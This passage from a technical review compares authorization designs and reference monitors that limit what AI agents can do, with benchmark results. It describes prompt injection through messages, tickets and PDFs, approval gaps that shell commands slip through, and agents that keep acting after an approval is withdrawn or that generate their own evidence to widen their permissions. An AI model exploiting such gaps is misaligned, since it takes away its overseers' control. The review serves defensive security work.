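The rewritten wording strongly affects the result. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, use this task to show that software often can't know the exact permissions at the start. The rewritten version avoids the problem by giving the agent the facts it was supposed to find: the colleague's name, her email address and the two channels.

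Sharma and colleagues expect agents to fill in such details before they submit a task. An agent could read Bob's message, add the address to the task and show the new text to the user for her signature. But if an attacker had changed the address in the message, the signed task would contain the attacker's address and every service would enforce it, unless the user noticed the mistake before signing. She would face only one such decision per task, which is better than a prompt for every call, but the evidence on approval prompts gives little reason to expect that she would read the text carefully.

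If a detail is still missing when the services receive the task, PAuth puts a placeholder in the slice and asks the user for it when the agent makes the call. This happened in the other 29 original tasks. Some of these questions are unavoidable because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a perfect model can't know what a particular user means by a word such as "urgent".

A service can also misread a task that looks clear. Sharma and colleagues argue that this is usually safe, because a wrong slice will block legitimate calls and is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number and amount by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but less so if the agent and the service make the same mistake, which is plausible when both use similar models. For example, "my Citi balance" might mean the amount on the last statement or the amount owed today. If the agent and the service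 both choose the wrong one, Chase will approve the wrong payment.

The refund task has a similar weakness. Its slice looks for the first incoming payment of 10.00 among recent transactions but doesn't check whether the sender is a friend. If a shop had just refunded the user 10.00 as well, the slice could send the money to the shop. The researchers counted this slice as a faithful translation, and it works on the benchmark's data.

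### What a signature proves

PAuth assumes that each service reports its own data accurately. Chase trusts Citi to report the Citi balance, as it would have to in any arrangement. But a signature only establishes where a value came from, not whether it is suitable for the task. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain store. The agent has to look up the price, and an attacker may have put a higher one on a web page. An envelope could prove that the price came from the search tool, but that tool is not an authoritative source for what Joe paid.

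Values can also change after the agent reads them. If the user's Citi balance rises, $100 is no longer a quarter of it. Sharma and colleagues leave this to the banks, which could hold the balance fixed during the transaction. They also rely on each service to keep sessions separate. Otherwise, an agent could replay a call in a different session from the one in which the user authorized it. This condition is significant because PAuth is meant to leave no permission in place once a task is complete.

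The services also learn more about the user than they do today. Every service involved receives the full text of the task. Chase also receives the Citi balance because it needs the figure to check the payment.

### Adoption by services or by a central monitor

Chase can check the amount only if Citi signs the balance, so one bank can't provide the full protection alone. Each service needs to translate tasks, understand the other services' tools and exchange signed values. For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that would hold the user's OAuth tokens, check calls against the task and forward the permitted ones as ordinary requests. Whoever controlled the proxy could do anything those tokens allow.

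*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks exact arguments at a single monitor between the agent and its tools, so the services don't have to change. A model first translates the user's request into permissions that specify which tools the agent may use, how often, and where each sensitive value must come from. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the monitor accepts an account number from that bill but rejects one from another message. It also rejects a second copy of the same payment.

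On AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2 percentage points. This tests resistance to attacks more directly than PAuth's altered calls do. In a subset of runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. But ToolFence requires services to trust its monitor to track where a value came from, whereas in PAuth's example Chase can verify Citi's signature itself.

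### Research, debugging and other open-ended work

PAuth's translator writes programs in a restricted form of Python that can call the available tools, use "if", do arithmetic and apply five simple functions such as "minimum" and "first". The model has to write out any repetition as a fixed number of steps. This suits a payment or a purchase, but nobody can say in advance how many times a debugging agent will have to run the tests, or write a formula for the text of its next patch.

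Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The agent finds that the crash happens only in the live system and the evidence is in a log outside the source code. After reading the log, it learns which other files to read and change. In research, too, one document often determines which to read next. An authorization service can't derive the exact calls from the request because the request doesn't contain the information that determines them.

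Even the weekly digest is only partly predictable, because an email service couldn't recalculate a summary that a model wrote from the tickets. Presumably, either PAuth would have to treat the text as a placeholder and ask the user, or the service would have to accept any text.

AgentDojo reveals little about such work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all do. In some, for example, the agent has to log in before it can pay, and then find a one-time code in the user's mailbox. These are the completion rates without any attack:

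| Model | No defense | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

Progent and DRIFT can revise their restrictions during the task, but both still blocked much of the necessary work for the three stronger models. The test did not include PAuth. The closest comparison is CaMeL, which also translates the request into a program in advance, but PAuth asks the user about an unexpected call instead of failing. Nobody was available to answer such a question in this test, because the agents had instructions to finish without asking for confirmation.

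ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether the user's request requires an unexpected step. If the model approves the step, the monitor adds the permission but still checks the arguments of every call that uses it. This could let a debugging agent open the log without interrupting the developer, but it relies on a model's judgment, which exact authorization was meant to avoid. With PAuth, the agent would have to ask the developer or submit a new task for her to sign whenever new information changed its plan.

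Sharma and colleagues recommend that the most sensitive services adopt PAuth directly, and say it can work alongside broader limits on what an agent can reach. An organization could therefore let the debugging agent read source files and run tests under ordinary permissions, but require exact authorization to release a particular version of the fix. Access to the log file would still require a separate decision, because the file is outside the source code and may contain customers' data.

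## What has to enforce the scope once it is decided?

A certificate or policy has no effect until software checks the agent's calls against it and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Security engineers call this software a reference monitor. It is a trusted component outside the model that checks every tool call before the call takes effect. It can run in a gateway in front of the tools, in the services that receive the calls, or in both.

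### One email through the monitor

Suppose the agent has finished the weekly digest and is ready to send it. The session has the sending certificate from Zhu and Wang's scheme, which allows one message to the manager, without attachments, within five minutes and only after the user confirms it. In a well-protected system, the call would go through these steps:

1. The model requests `send_email` with a recipient, a subject and a body. It has no email token and cannot open a network connection of its own.
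2. The agent's software passes the request to the monitor with the user's identity and the session's identifier. The software supplies both, so the model cannot alter them.
3. The monitor finds the scope record for that user and session and checks that it has not expired.
4. The monitor compares each argument with the record. The recipient matches, and there are no attachments.
5. The user sees the recipient and the full text and confirms. The monitor stores a fingerprint of what she saw, so her answer covers only this message.
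6. The monitor checks again that the permission is valid and unused, marks it as used, adds the email token and forwards the request to the email service.
7. The monitor logs the call and returns the result to the model without the token.

The path depends on six requirements, and the digest could go wrong without any one of them:

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every call passes the monitor | The agent runs a command-line mail program, and the monitor never sees the message |
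| Credentials stay out of the model's reach | The agent copies the email token from a settings file and calls the service itself |
| The scope record names the user, the session and an expiry time | The agent reuses the permission in another session next week |
| Only trusted channels can change the record | A line in a support ticket adds a second recipient |
| A missing or malformed decision means refusal | The policy software crashes, and every call goes through |
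| The monitor knows each call's real effect | The user approves a script called `report.sh`, which emails the tickets to a stranger |

Even with all six in place, permitted calls can still do harm together unless the monitor also has rules on sequences of calls.

### Credentials and the scope record

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. The agent signs in to the gateway through OAuth, and the gateway signs in to each tool with a separate credential that an identity service stores. The model therefore has no email token to leak. Someone who steals the agent's gateway login can still make calls, but only those the gateway's rules allow.

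The gateway also needs the identity of the person the agent is working for. Otherwise, as AWS warns, every call runs with the agent's own permissions. That is how the new hire in Wing Security's example saw customer data he could not have opened himself. A rule that refers to the user can prevent this, for instance by letting clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients.

The session and expiry time matter because a permission can stay valid after the task it was granted for has ended. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, approvals from earlier harmless tasks let injected actions through in later ones. A record that named the original session would not have matched the later tasks.

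### Who can change the scope record?

If the model can edit its own scope record, an instruction in a support ticket can cause it to do so. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway of the same name that supervises coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. (The Wang and colleagues who sorted incident reports are a different group.) The gateway's optional session scope profile records the authority a task requires. Only channels reserved for the operator can grant authority in the profile, so text that an attacker can influence cannot widen it.

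The profile can also only make decisions stricter. ClawSentry can allow a call, defer it for review or block it, and the combined decision is in effect

stricter of (decision by the other checks, decision by the profile)

The gateway can defer or block an email that the profile doesn't cover, even if the other checks would allow it. A badly written profile may therefore stop useful work, but it can't let through anything the other checks would block.

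This rule fits awkwardly with Wang and colleagues' reason for having profiles, which is that some tasks legitimately need to write to a deployment folder that general rules treat as dangerous. A check that can only tighten decisions doesn't help such a task if the general rules have already blocked it.

On a benchmark of malicious skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent), ClawSentry reduced attack success from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0% across five agent configurations. The agents also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks in those poisoned sessions, a drop of 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points, partly because the unattended test treated every deferred call as blocked. With clean skills, they completed 98.7% of tasks. These figures are for the whole system, which also inspects skills before use and keeps a record of refused actions. The researchers tested ClawSentry without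 each of those two features separately but not without the scope profile, so the profile's contribution is unknown.

### When the monitor gets no decision

A monitor may depend on other software for its decision, and that software can fail. One of the setups in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), a separate program that decides whether a service should allow a request. If OPA returns nothing or a malformed response, the service refuses the request. SEAgent's default is riskier because it allows a call when no policy matches.

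Refusing by default means that the agent can stop working during an outage or when a person who has to approve a call doesn't respond. AWS recommends a time limit and a second person to ask, so that silence doesn't block a legitimate action indefinitely. ClawSentry falls back on its fixed rules if the model that reviews unclear actions is unavailable, but it doesn't release an action that needed the review.

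### Why shell commands are hard to check

A monitor can check a `send_email` call against a scope record because the call has a fixed form and a named recipient. Many coding agents also have a shell tool, which accepts any command the operating system can run. The text of a command such as `python3 setup.py` gives little indication of what it will do, and the script may start other programs. A command to delete a particular folder can also be written in many ways.

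Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product actually did. The vendors have fixed all of them. These are some examples:

| What somebody had approved | What the product ran or used |
|---|---|
| `sh ./script.sh` | The same script after its contents had changed |
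| A command on the screen | The command with arguments that the display left out |
| A command in one folder | The same command in another folder |
| A command by name | A different program with that name, after the system's search path changed |
| A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name |

In 12 of the 17 cases, the product recorded the approval too loosely or showed the user too little, and nothing had changed between approval and execution. Thirteen advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes occur than of how common they are.

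ClawSentry tries to translate every call into a description of its effect, including the action and its target. A deletion should then look the same whether the agent uses a shell command, a helper script or a dedicated tool. This also lets the gateway detect when an agent repeats a refused action by another route. Without memory of earlier refusals, attack success rose from 12.7% to 19.3% on a sample of 60 cases. But if ClawSentry can't work out what a script does, it relies on a model, so the translation isn't always exact.

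An operating-system sandbox avoids much of this translation. It checks the files a program opens and the network connections it makes, however the command was written. If the sandbox blocks all connections except the one to the gateway, a script can't email a ticket to a stranger directly and has to send the request through the monitor, which helps enforce complete mediation.

However, a sandbox can do little to restrict actions based on what the data means. If it allows a direct connection to the email service, it can't easily distinguish a message to the manager from one to a stranger. It works best alongside the gateway, which can check the recipient while the sandbox blocks other routes. The sandbox doesn't protect against commands that run outside it, as approved commands do in Codex.

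### Four ways to check the same request

*Compromise Is Not Consequence*, published in October 2026, tests whether enforcement still works after a model has given in to an attack. It separates two events that many tests combine. For a request *q* and a way of checking it *p*, let *C*(*q*) be 1 if the request goes beyond the user's task and *E*(*q*, *p*) be 1 if the service carries it out. Harm occurs when both are 1:

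*H*(*q*, *p*) = *C*(*q*) × *E*(*q*, *p*)

In an ordinary comparison, the model runs again for each defense and may request a deletion in one run but not in the next. The experiment avoids this by replaying the same request. The model reads content with a hidden instruction and makes its next request once. The software then submits that exact request under four conditions, restoring the data to the same state each time:

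| Condition | Limits the action and resource | Requires a secret key as well as the token | Asks a separate policy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | No | No | No |
| Scoped token | Yes | No | No |
| Sender-bound token | Yes | Yes | No |
| External policy engine (OPA) | Yes | No | Yes |

The 128 scenarios involve files, calendars, mail and payments. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of a file and the retrieved text tells the agent to delete it. Five small open models each attempted every scenario ten times:

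| Model | Requests beyond the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out under any of the other three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 (35.5% of all valid decisions) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests beyond their tasks. Of these, 405 failed even with the broad token, for reasons such as tool errors. Anyone who counted only completed attacks could have credited those failures to the defense.

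According to the paper, the zeros are unsurprising, because a correctly enforced limit on actions and resources should stop a request outside it. The sender-bound token and OPA had no advantage over the simpler scoped token here, but the main test didn't involve stolen tokens or complicated policies. OPA was also slower, typically taking 14 to 24 milliseconds per request, compared with about 2 milliseconds or less under the other conditions.

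In the attacked runs under the scoped conditions, the service didn't refuse any of the 2,463 permitted requests. After refusing a harmful request, the service gave the model one more turn. The model continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and condition, either by making a permitted request or by not calling a tool. The experiment didn't measure whether the model then gave the user a correct answer.

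A smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks did measure task completion. In 24 runs under attack with each token, 11 attacks succeeded with the broad token and none with the scoped token. But the agent completed the user's task in only 5 runs with the broad token and 6 with the scoped token, so the test provides little evidence about how much useful work a narrow scope preserves.

In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The scoped token allowed both because it specified the action and the account but not the number of payments. To enforce a limit on that number, the monitor has to record each use as the payment goes through. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the check before either is recorded.

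### Checking again at the moment of effect

A permission can also end after the system has correctly checked it. For example, the user might confirm the digest and then withdraw her approval while the message waits in a queue. In work first posted in July 2026, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system checks the permission again at the last point where it can still stop the effect. The check and the effect form one indivisible operation, so the permission cannot change between them.

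The system checks for a complete justification, which has five parts. There must be an active approval, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, the request must match the approved action exactly, and the part of the workflow making the request must not have been canceled.

All five parts have to belong to the same justification. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is current. A system that checks those facts separately would allow the change, although nobody's live approval covers version 8. The rule has to be

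there is a justification *J* such that every part of *J* is valid now

The weaker rule, that each part is valid in *some* justification, lets the system assemble an approval that nobody gave.

To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and changed an approval or a relevant fact partway through. The instructions told the models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. This table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when nothing enforced the rule:

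| Model | No warning | Warning about the change | Tool for checking the current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The numbers for Claude Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's service refused some runs. The stronger models nearly always respected a warning, but most didn't reliably check for changes on their own. With commit-time authorization, there were no unauthorized changes. This follows from the test's design, which used the same rule to enforce permissions and to judge the results.

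Sometimes even a careful model has no chance to respond when the facts change after a person approves a call. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause for approval and then carry out the call without rechecking the facts. In 23 test runs, the approval became invalid before the call ran, and LangChain made all 28 unauthorized changes. With that check added, the system refused all 28.

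An agent can keep working after the system refuses an action. In a coding test, the owner withdrew the agent's permission to publish to a live system and didn't tell the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models tried to publish in all 12 runs, and the system refused. In 11 of them, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test system for which it had separate permission.

The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A larger problem arises when several agents work on the same item. In one test, 16 workers tried to change the same record, each with approval for its current version. Only one could succeed, because its change created a new version that the other approvals didn't cover.

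The method also requires cooperation from the service that makes the change permanent. An email provider, for example, has to support checking the user's approval record as it sends a message. When two services cooperate, the one that holds the approval can issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the other uses it up as it makes the change. The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the user withdraws her approval, so revocation isn't immediate unless the system uses something like a revocable handle.

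### Narrower tokens for sub-agents

An agent that delegates work also has to delegate some of its access. The digest agent might ask a sub-agent to summarize the tickets, and that sub-agent needs permission to read them but not to send email. With ordinary OAuth, the main agent can't make a narrower token itself, because the authorization server either signs the token or keeps a record of what it allows. If the agent edits a signed token, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects it.

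The main agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower token through an extension called token exchange, but it must contact the server at every handover. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a narrow permission in detail but don't let the token's holder create one. An agent that needs to work quickly, or without a connection to the server, may therefore pass on its full token.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. This is attenuation, which means passing on a permission in a narrower form and never a wider one. For the digest, the tokens could look like this:

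| | Main agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The authorization server | The main agent |
| Tools | Search tickets, send email | Search tickets |
| Limits | Tickets from this week, up to 500 results; email to the manager | Tickets from this week, up to 100 results |
| Expires after | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

The sub-agent presents both tokens to the ticket system, which checks them in order:

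1. The authorization server that the ticket system trusts signed the main agent's token.
2. The main agent signed the sub-agent's token with the key named in its own token.
3. The sub-agent's token allows nothing that the main agent's token doesn't, and expires no later.
4. The requested search stays within the limits of the sub-agent's token.
5. The sub-agent has signed this particular request with its own key.

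If *A*₀ is the set of calls the first token allows and *A*ₙ the set the last one allows, a valid chain always satisfies

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *A*ₙ

Each new token also contains a fingerprint of the one before it. This stops an agent working on two tasks from attaching a token made for one task to the other task's chain.

Under Niyikiza's rules, if a token limits any argument of a tool, the service has to refuse arguments the token doesn't mention. For example, if the email permission covers only the recipient, subject and body, the model can't add a hidden "bcc" recipient. The service also has to refuse the call if it encounters a kind of limit it doesn't recognize.

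Such tokens could prevent many of the violations in Xu and colleagues' tests, where supervisors weakened or dropped the user's limits when passing on a task. The limits in a token would still apply, whatever the supervisor wrote. But the main agent has to choose the narrower permissions, and although the chain prevents it from passing on more than it has, it may still pass on more than the sub-agent needs.

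The tokens don't limit how often or in what order an agent makes permitted calls, so a monitor would still have to enforce the limit of one email. The original token also stays valid after an agent derives a narrower one. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden contrasted this with macaroons, an earlier kind of token in which adding a restriction removes the key for the broader version. He asked what would stop a sub-agent from reusing the main agent's token. Niki Niyikiza replied that the sub-agent would also need the main agent's secret key, and that the main agent keeps its token so that it can delegate to several sub-agents. Anyone who steals the key can use the token until it expires or somebody revokes it. The proposal leaves revocation to other mechanisms and recommends short token lifetimes.

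*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) takes a more centralized approach. A token service issues a replacement token each time one agent hands over to another, preserving the record of who started the transaction. The service is therefore involved in every handover, which Niyikiza's proposal is meant to avoid.

Developers can't yet rely on Niyikiza's format as a standard. The latest version, dated June 15, 2026, is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It has no formal standing there and expires on December 17, 2026. Niyikiza has asked whether the OAuth working group considers the problem part of its remit. The design is also still changing. The March version had separate token types for delegating and for calling tools, and switching between them required a new key. The June version drops the distinction and recommends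 separate keys but doesn't require them.

### What Microsoft and AWS ask for

Both companies tell customers to enforce limits outside the model. AWS says that instructions in a prompt are not enough because an attacker can manipulate them. Microsoft likewise warns against trusting a claim that the agent will only do a certain thing. Their guidance covers some of the requirements better than others:

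| Requirement | Microsoft (July 2026) | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Check every call | Each service checks the agent's role and scope again | A gateway checks each call before it runs |
| Protect credentials | A separate identity for each agent, with no shared secrets | An identity service stores the tools' credentials |
| Limit permissions in time | Temporary access that ends with the workflow | A review every three months |
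| Refuse by default | Lists of approved tools and high-impact operations | Refusal unless a rule allows the call |
| Check what a call does | Separate tools or roles for reading and writing | Rules on the call's arguments |
| Derive the scope from the user's request | Not covered | Not covered |
| Narrow permissions for sub-agents | Not covered | Not covered |

The AWS column covers AWS's guidance on authorizing tools. AWS has a separate recommendation on least privilege with changing boundaries. Microsoft goes further on time limits and advises organizations to examine the combined effect of an agent's roles. AWS describes the gateway in more detail, including a trial mode that records what a new rule would have blocked without blocking it.

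An administrator following either company's guidance could enforce the weekly digest's limits by writing them in advance. Neither company explains how to derive limits when the user types a new request, or discusses shell commands whose effects differ from their text. Microsoft's advice that every service should check each call would catch some of these commands. For instance, a command that tries to read a customer record would still have to pass the customer database's own check.

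## Should the scope stay fixed for the whole session?

A reference monitor can enforce a scope record that never changes or one that changes at every step, and designers disagree about which is better. A fixed scope is easy to review, and nothing the agent reads can widen it. But agents often discover what they need as they work, so a scope chosen at the start may block legitimate work or have to be so broad that it allows much more than the task needs.

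### Too narrow or too broad

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for setting permissions before the agent starts. Its classifier predicts all the permissions a task needs from the task description, which a compromised agent cannot influence once it is running.

*MetaPermit* (2026) raises the usual objection that policies written in advance become less useful when a task requires actions nobody anticipated. The AgentDyn results support this. CaMeL plans every call before the agent starts, and it completed none of the tasks that required a change of plan.

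People often respond to a fixed scope by granting more than they expect to need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had excess privileges. Those workflows are ordinary automation, so the figure is stronger evidence about how people set permissions than about agents.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, explain why no single fixed set fits a long session. They define what the agent needs for task step *q* in state *S* as a family of sets:

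Need(*S*, *q*) = { *X* : at least one plan that completes *q* from *S* requests only effects in *X* }

The permissions an agent needs can change during a session. If a developer replaces a local test program with one that reports to a remote service, every plan that runs the tests now needs network access. Even if the agent and its tools stay the same, a coding agent that has finished editing and testing needs a new permission to publish its work. A fixed scope must either include that permission while the agent is still reading code or stop the agent before it can publish.

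### How PORTICO opens and closes permissions

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents a middle course. (He also proposed commit-time authorization.) His reference monitor for coding agents, PORTICO, adds and withdraws permissions during a task, following rules that somebody wrote before it began. Those rules come from a task contract, which PORTICO compiles into four parts:

- **Initial permissions**, which the agent has from the start.
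- **Grant rules**, which list further permissions the agent may request and the phases of work in which it may request them.
- **Closure rules**, which name the events that end a grant.
- **Deny rules**, which no grant can override, such as a ban on network access.

In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The contract initially allows only the first file and its test. A grant rule covers the second file, and a deny rule covers unrelated packaging notes.

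| What happens | PORTICO's response | Source files the agent can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Provides the initial permissions | `api.py` |
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses | `api.py` |
| The agent requests access to the serialization file | Finds a matching grant rule and issues a grant | `api.py` and `serialization.py` |
| The agent reads and edits the serialization file | Allows both calls | `api.py` and `serialization.py` |
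| The tests pass | Ends the grant | `api.py` |
| The agent tries to use the serialization file again | Refuses, because the grant has ended | `api.py` |
| The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses | `api.py` |

A grant gives the agent handles, which resemble the capabilities in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem. Each handle is a reference that the monitor ties to one task, one resource, one type of access and one grant period. A file's name may remain in the model's context after the grant ends, but the name alone doesn't give the model access.

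The agent can request a grant that the contract already provides for, but it cannot create a new rule. It also cannot end a grant by claiming to have finished, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test the monitor itself ran, a change of workflow phase or an authenticated decision by a person. After a grant closes, the agent needs a new trusted event to regain the permission.

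The contract's author knew that the agent might need the serialization file, but not when. PORTICO therefore does not help with a need that nobody foresaw. The initial permissions and the grant rules together set an upper limit on the agent's scope, which varies within that limit.

### What the fixed narrow version blocked

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with and without grants. Without them, the agent kept its initial permissions for the whole task, which amounts to a narrow fixed scope. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder 30B on 37 coding tasks, with five runs of each:

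| Arrangement | Runs that completed the task | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| One fixed list of tools and paths for every task | 97% | 92% |
| Sandbox | 97% | 91% |
| PORTICO, initial permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with grants | 87% | 100% |

Grants recovered most of the work that the narrow scope had blocked. However, Santos-Grueiro designed this set to include many tasks that go beyond the initial permissions. On 14 other tasks, in which misleading or hostile material surrounded a legitimate goal, 94% of runs finished under the narrow scope. How much work a fixed scope blocks therefore depends heavily on how often tasks need permissions outside it.

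The perfect scores in the last column are less informative, because the same contract determined both what the monitor allowed and what counted as a violation. They show that the monitor enforced the contract, but not that the contract was right.

Even with grants, PORTICO left 24 of the 185 runs unfinished, compared with 5 under the fixed list or the sandbox. Some grants were too narrow, and in other cases the agent had no way to request what it needed. The monitor also blocked some harmless actions near hostile content, and the model was sometimes unreliable.

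### Does it help to take permissions back?

To separate the effect of withdrawing permissions from the effect of granting them late, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of the monitor. It issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. The two versions performed equally well until a grant was due to close:

| Test | PORTICO | Version that never revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
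| Later attempts to reuse a read permission | 10 of 10 rejected | 10 of 10 permitted |
| Forbidden writes with an old handle, in a fixed script | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |
| Forbidden effects when a live model received an instruction to reuse an old handle | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |

The last row covers changes to files and version-control data, and connections to simulated outside servers. The results follow almost directly from the designs, since only one of them ends the handles. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that the protocol works, and warns against reading the live tests as estimates of how often attacks would succeed. The tests do show that access can be revoked without interfering with the work that justified granting it.

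Revoking access can interfere with later work, though. Qwen3-Coder finished all 14 tasks in real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, both under PORTICO and under the version that never revokes access. In tests with other models, 31 of 42 combinations of task and model succeeded under PORTICO, while all 42 succeeded without revocation. Some grants closed too early, some contracts provided no trusted way to reopen access, and some models failed to ask for it again.

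Santos-Grueiro also tested whether hiding unavailable permissions from the model reduces the number of forbidden requests. In one set of tasks, the monitor blocked 67 requests when it hid these permissions and 84 when it showed them, but in another set it blocked 48 when it hid them and 39 when it showed them. The monitor prevented every forbidden effect in both sets, so the protection came from checking the calls.

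Writing the contracts is the largest unmeasured burden. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't finish its task, and when he wrongly allowed access to the packaging notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. Yu and colleagues' Step Lease avoided such mistakes only because it took each step's permissions from an answer key. PORTICO needs a person to write contracts that are nearly as accurate as that key.

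### Varying the scope below a fixed ceiling

Software could avoid detailed contracts by adjusting the scope to whatever the agent appears to need. Zhang and Zhang, writing in July 2026, explain that this is dangerous because the software would have to infer the need from the agent's plan and current state, and an attacker who can change those can also change what the agent appears to need. If an attacker's support ticket gets the model to look up another client, the new plan does require customer records, and software that follows the plan would grant access to them.

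Zhang and Zhang therefore let the scope follow the need only up to a ceiling *B*, which the user fixes when she authorizes the agent. If the software proposes scope *P*′(*t*) at time *t*, the agent receives

*P*(*t*) = *P*′(*t*) ∩ *B*

The scope can shrink at any time. Before expanding it or exchanging one permission for another, the software must have some evidence that the change is justified, such as a passed test. Raising *B* always requires a new grant from the user, no matter how much evidence there is.

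The agent may be able to produce the evidence itself, for example by writing tests that are easy to pass. An attacker who controls the agent could then obtain every permission below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the security guarantee is *B*, however small the scope is at a given moment. A smaller scope still reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes. It also limits an attacker if some permissions require evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent audit.

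They make the same point about schemes that give agents more autonomy after a period of good performance. If the agent can generate its own good record, the only limit the scheme guarantees is the one at the highest level of autonomy, even while the agent is at the lowest.

The scope also tends to rise towards the ceiling, because a test the agent has passed remains passed. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps or since the last phase of work. This doesn't lower the guaranteed limit, because the agent could earn the permission again in the same way. PORTICO is stricter, since the agent cannot reopen a closed grant by its own request.

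A fixed ceiling also depends on the monitor having accurate information about what each tool does. Suppose the agent's software loads a new network tool without reporting it to the monitor, and the agent then runs a permitted test that sends its output to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request to run a test and allows it every time. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant specify which changes to the agent leave it valid. An unexpected new tool, a different model or a new sub-agent would suspend the grant, even if every request stayed below the ceiling. This matters for MCP because a server can change its tools during a session.

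Zhang and Zhang offer proofs but no experiments, and they have no general method for choosing the ceiling. A high ceiling provides little protection and a low one interrupts useful work, so part of the original problem remains. The ceiling also limits each effect separately and doesn't track information, so it can't prevent harmful combinations of permitted calls.

### Should scope follow the task instead of the session?

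Sessions can include several tasks, and a ceiling for the whole session has to cover them all. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that an agent's permissions should follow what the user currently wants done, regardless of how long the session lasts. Their system, IntentCap, gives the agent short leases for particular operations. Like Zhu and Wang's intent certificates, these leases are temporary and narrow, but IntentCap also controls where each part of a lease may come from:

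| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure |
| Tool definitions | How to call each tool and which credentials it may use |
| Tool results and files | Observed values |

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. The issue may include text from the PDFs, but the repository's name must come from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF leads the agent to try an attacker's repository, the checker finds no matching words in the request and blocks the call. The rule also catches accidental errors, such as the agent reading a table heading as the repository's name.

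A language model proposes each lease, and ordinary software checks it before the call takes effect. The leases can only become narrower:

subtask's lease ⊆ task's lease ⊆ what the user authorized

In the example, the lease for the issue allows one issue and expires as soon as the agent creates it.

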